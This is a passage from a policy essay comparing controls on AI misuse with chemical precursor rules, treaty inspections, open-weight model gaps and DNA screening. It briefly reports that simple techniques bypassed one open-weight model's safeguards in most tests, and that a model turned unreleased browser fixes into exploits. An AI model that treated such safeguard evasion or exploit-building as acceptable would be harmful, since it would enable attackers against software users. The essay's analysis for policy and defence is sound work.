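
### Acting on a warning

Norway's security service had Breivik's name almost eight months before his attack but did not look it up, although a check might not have stopped him. AI companies can act on their own warnings, so they depend less on the police than customs officers do. A company that sees someone using an account to prepare an attack can close the account the same day.

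Closing the account ends that person's access to one product. Khalid Aldawsari, the student in Texas, ordered from a second chemical company when the first began asking questions, and a banned AI user can likewise switch to another provider. Someone outside the company then has to act, so the company has to tell a competitor, a likely victim or the police. Wider sharing would catch more of the people who switch, but it would also spread the names of users whom a filter had flagged by mistake.

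### Moving to another source

When home methamphetamine laboratories in the United States closed, imports replaced what they had made, and drug use hardly changed. Similarly, people who are refused by a company with a closed AI model can download an open-weight one. The lesson that people can switch to another source applies more strongly to AI than to drugs, because traffickers have to smuggle every shipment, while anyone can copy a model file as often as they like.

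An open-weight substitute may even be cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $85 with an older closed model of similar ability. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks in a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

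If people who switch run the model on their own computers, there is also no company that can see their requests or close their accounts. Some of them will be attackers and others will be law-abiding people who dislike being monitored, so a strict company may annoy law-abiding users and lose sight of attackers.

The comparison with methamphetamine does not hold for quality. Drug users got an equally strong product from abroad, but an attacker who turns to an open-weight model gets roughly the capabilities that the best closed models had some months earlier.

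### How a model differs from a chemical

A bomb uses up its ingredients, so anyone who wants to make a second one must buy more, and a government can take a product off the shelves. A model can be reused indefinitely, and AISI points out that once its weights are public, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to avoid. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. They also discuss a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the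 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Congress was thus more cautious about restricting instructions than it later was about fertiliser, which it told DHS to regulate. An AI model has something in common with both instructions and fertiliser.

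Conversations also reveal far more than receipts. A receipt for drain cleaner shows a product and a date, while a month of chatbot conversations may cover an illness, a divorce and a business plan. An identity check is a small burden at a pharmacy counter, but it becomes a large one if an AI company stores the name with the conversations. Wybitul accepts that his scheme creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends using auditing tools designed to protect privacy.

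The detail in a conversation could also help innocent people. A chemical seller who sees a nervous man with cash knows little else about him, whereas an AI company can often tell from the rest of a conversation that an alarming question is for a crime novel. Attackers can also pretend to be writing a novel, so the extra context helps less than it seems to.

Finally, a model has far more uses than a chemical. A ban on strong acid affects people who etch metal, but when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, people lost help with every kind of work. Restricting a model by subject avoids this, and Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Its schedules list precursors as well as weapons, which he takes as evidence that experts can break a dangerous activity into parts and grade each one. Knowledge is harder to grade this way. A chemical can be identified by its formula,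 but a question about viruses may be for a school essay or may be one step in a plan that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. Wybitul concedes that in some cases lawful users may need every piece. European law has the same difficulty with acetone, which stays on open sale because so many people use it.

### Inspecting countries and companies

Wasil and colleagues draw their main lesson from comparing two treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit a member country at short notice, and the country cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but still ran a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned about the programme from defectors. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification and technical staff who can keep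 up with changes in the field.

They also find that openness conflicts with secrecy. Inspectors of AI companies might want to see code and data centres that hold trade secrets, and governments will probably accept this only if they think the danger is serious. Enforcement is weak even with good inspectors. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and Russia's vetoes at the UN Security Council shielded Syria from many of the consequences.

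Inspections under an AI treaty would burden companies and governments but not ordinary users, as the chemical treaty does. Inspectors can count tonnes of a chemical, and a weapons programme needs a plant to make them. Large training runs need big data centres, which are also hard to hide. But a finished model is much easier to hide, so a treaty would be better at controlling who builds new models than at controlling who has copies of existing ones.

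### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about three to seven months, depending partly on the ability measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity and places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The table also includes AISI's estimate from July and an average from May in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

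| Ability compared | Date of estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the July figure is an improvement for open models. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The gap also grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

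Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so these figures may understate the head start of their own staff and chosen partners.

A government could try to close this source by banning the release of powerful open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of people who use AI without renting it from a large company, among others farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease on a phone with no signal. People can also run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, so a ban would take away one of the few ways to use advanced AI without being monitored.

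### What a few months are worth

Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos Preview model gives some idea of what defenders can do with a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues wrote about five months after Anthropic announced the model, and by then, they report, comparable models had reached attackers. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction was worthwhile and that a rival is careless. The number of vulnerabilities found also does not show how many were fixed.

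The value of delaying attackers' access to a new model depends on how fast defenders make repairs. Suppose attackers with the model could do €100 million of damage in the first month, and repairs cut the damage they could do by 20 per cent each month, whether or not they have the model. If attackers get it at once, the total damage is €500 million. If they get it six months later, they do €26 million of damage in their first month and €131 million in total, so the delay prevents 74 per cent of the damage.

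| Monthly fall in damage from repairs | Prevented by a 3-month delay | Prevented by a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 74% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the delay only postpones the damage. The restriction can also slow repairs, because it keeps the model from many defenders. If repairs cut the damage by only 10 per cent a month during the six months, and by 20 per cent afterwards, the delay prevents 47 per cent of the damage instead of 74. This slowdown is the strongest reason to admit small security teams quickly, and it means that lost access harms security as well as the people refused.

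A security fix protects users only once it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions they tested, taking no more than two days for each, while Firefox sends out updates weekly. It failed against Chrome, which also updates weekly. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out, which takes nothing away from ordinary users.

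Open-weight developers can also give defenders a short head start. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At a repair rate of 20 per cent a month, a two-week head start would prevent about a tenth of the damage.

Some people think it is already too late to restrict access. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare, took a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to mean that they no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. He agreed. AISI is less final about much the same facts and treats the gap as time to prepare. Both views can be right about any one model, since its abilities will spread but the delay can still be useful. They differ more on whether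 to keep restricting each new model, which makes sense only if defenders use the delay to prepare.

### Surveillance or resilience

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that safety might require mass surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few people among billions would use one.

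The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it polices and governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. He argues that a civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to be able to deal with any invention that could cause this. He writes that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

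Surveillance would have to be nearly perfect to work in such a world. If ten people try to use the weapon and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is still almost a 10 per cent chance that someone succeeds. No chemical control comes close to that standard. The bombings that led to those controls killed dozens or hundreds of people, while a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale would kill more than a billion, so the controls' record is no guide to what would be worth giving up to prevent one.

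Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, and he leaves open whether more surveillance would be desirable overall. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological progress is not bound to continue. The first objection is weaker if one person could cause a catastrophe alone. Another worry is that a government able to watch everyone could itself become a danger.

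In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience, the ability to withstand harm from any source and recover from it, their main answer to catastrophic risks. In a later essay, they argue that if restriction gains a few months at most, governments should focus on defences such as better security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids. They point out that software that finds flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and that defenders gained from it because they know their own systems best.

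Critics of restriction also object that it burdens AI companies and their lawful customers rather than the people who commit crimes, and that strict enforcement would need ever more control over what people may publish. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes the risk of mass deaths from misused AI more seriously than many of these critics do, but still thinks a strict regime would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

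Resilience is difficult because many separate bodies have to do the work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record here and that the transition will not be smooth. Their case is also stronger for computers than for disease, because a hospital can restore its files after an attack but deaths in an epidemic can't be undone. Whether Bostrom or his critics are right about a particular ability depends largely on whether defenders can repair the harm, and on how many people one attacker could reach before they do.

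### Guarding the physical steps

Despite these differences, Bostrom and the resilience camp both favour checks on the materials for biological attacks. A would-be attacker who has learned something from an AI model still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill. These supplies may include synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders checks whether the requested sequence matches that of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

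Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, partly because both help whether or not an attacker used AI. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines for making it. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

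Of the measures proposed for AI, controls on the supply of synthetic DNA are the closest to what governments already do with chemicals. They put the duty on suppliers, and few ordinary users would notice because few order DNA. They also work against someone who has an open-weight model with no safeguards. The amateurs whom Bostrom would license would lose the most, much as hobby chemists did in Europe.

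The method does not help against hacking, which needs no controlled material. In biology, it depends on every supplier taking part. Under Australia's voluntary code for precursors, a buyer could look for a shop that ignored the rules. Similarly, if one DNA company turns a customer away, the customer could try another, perhaps abroad.
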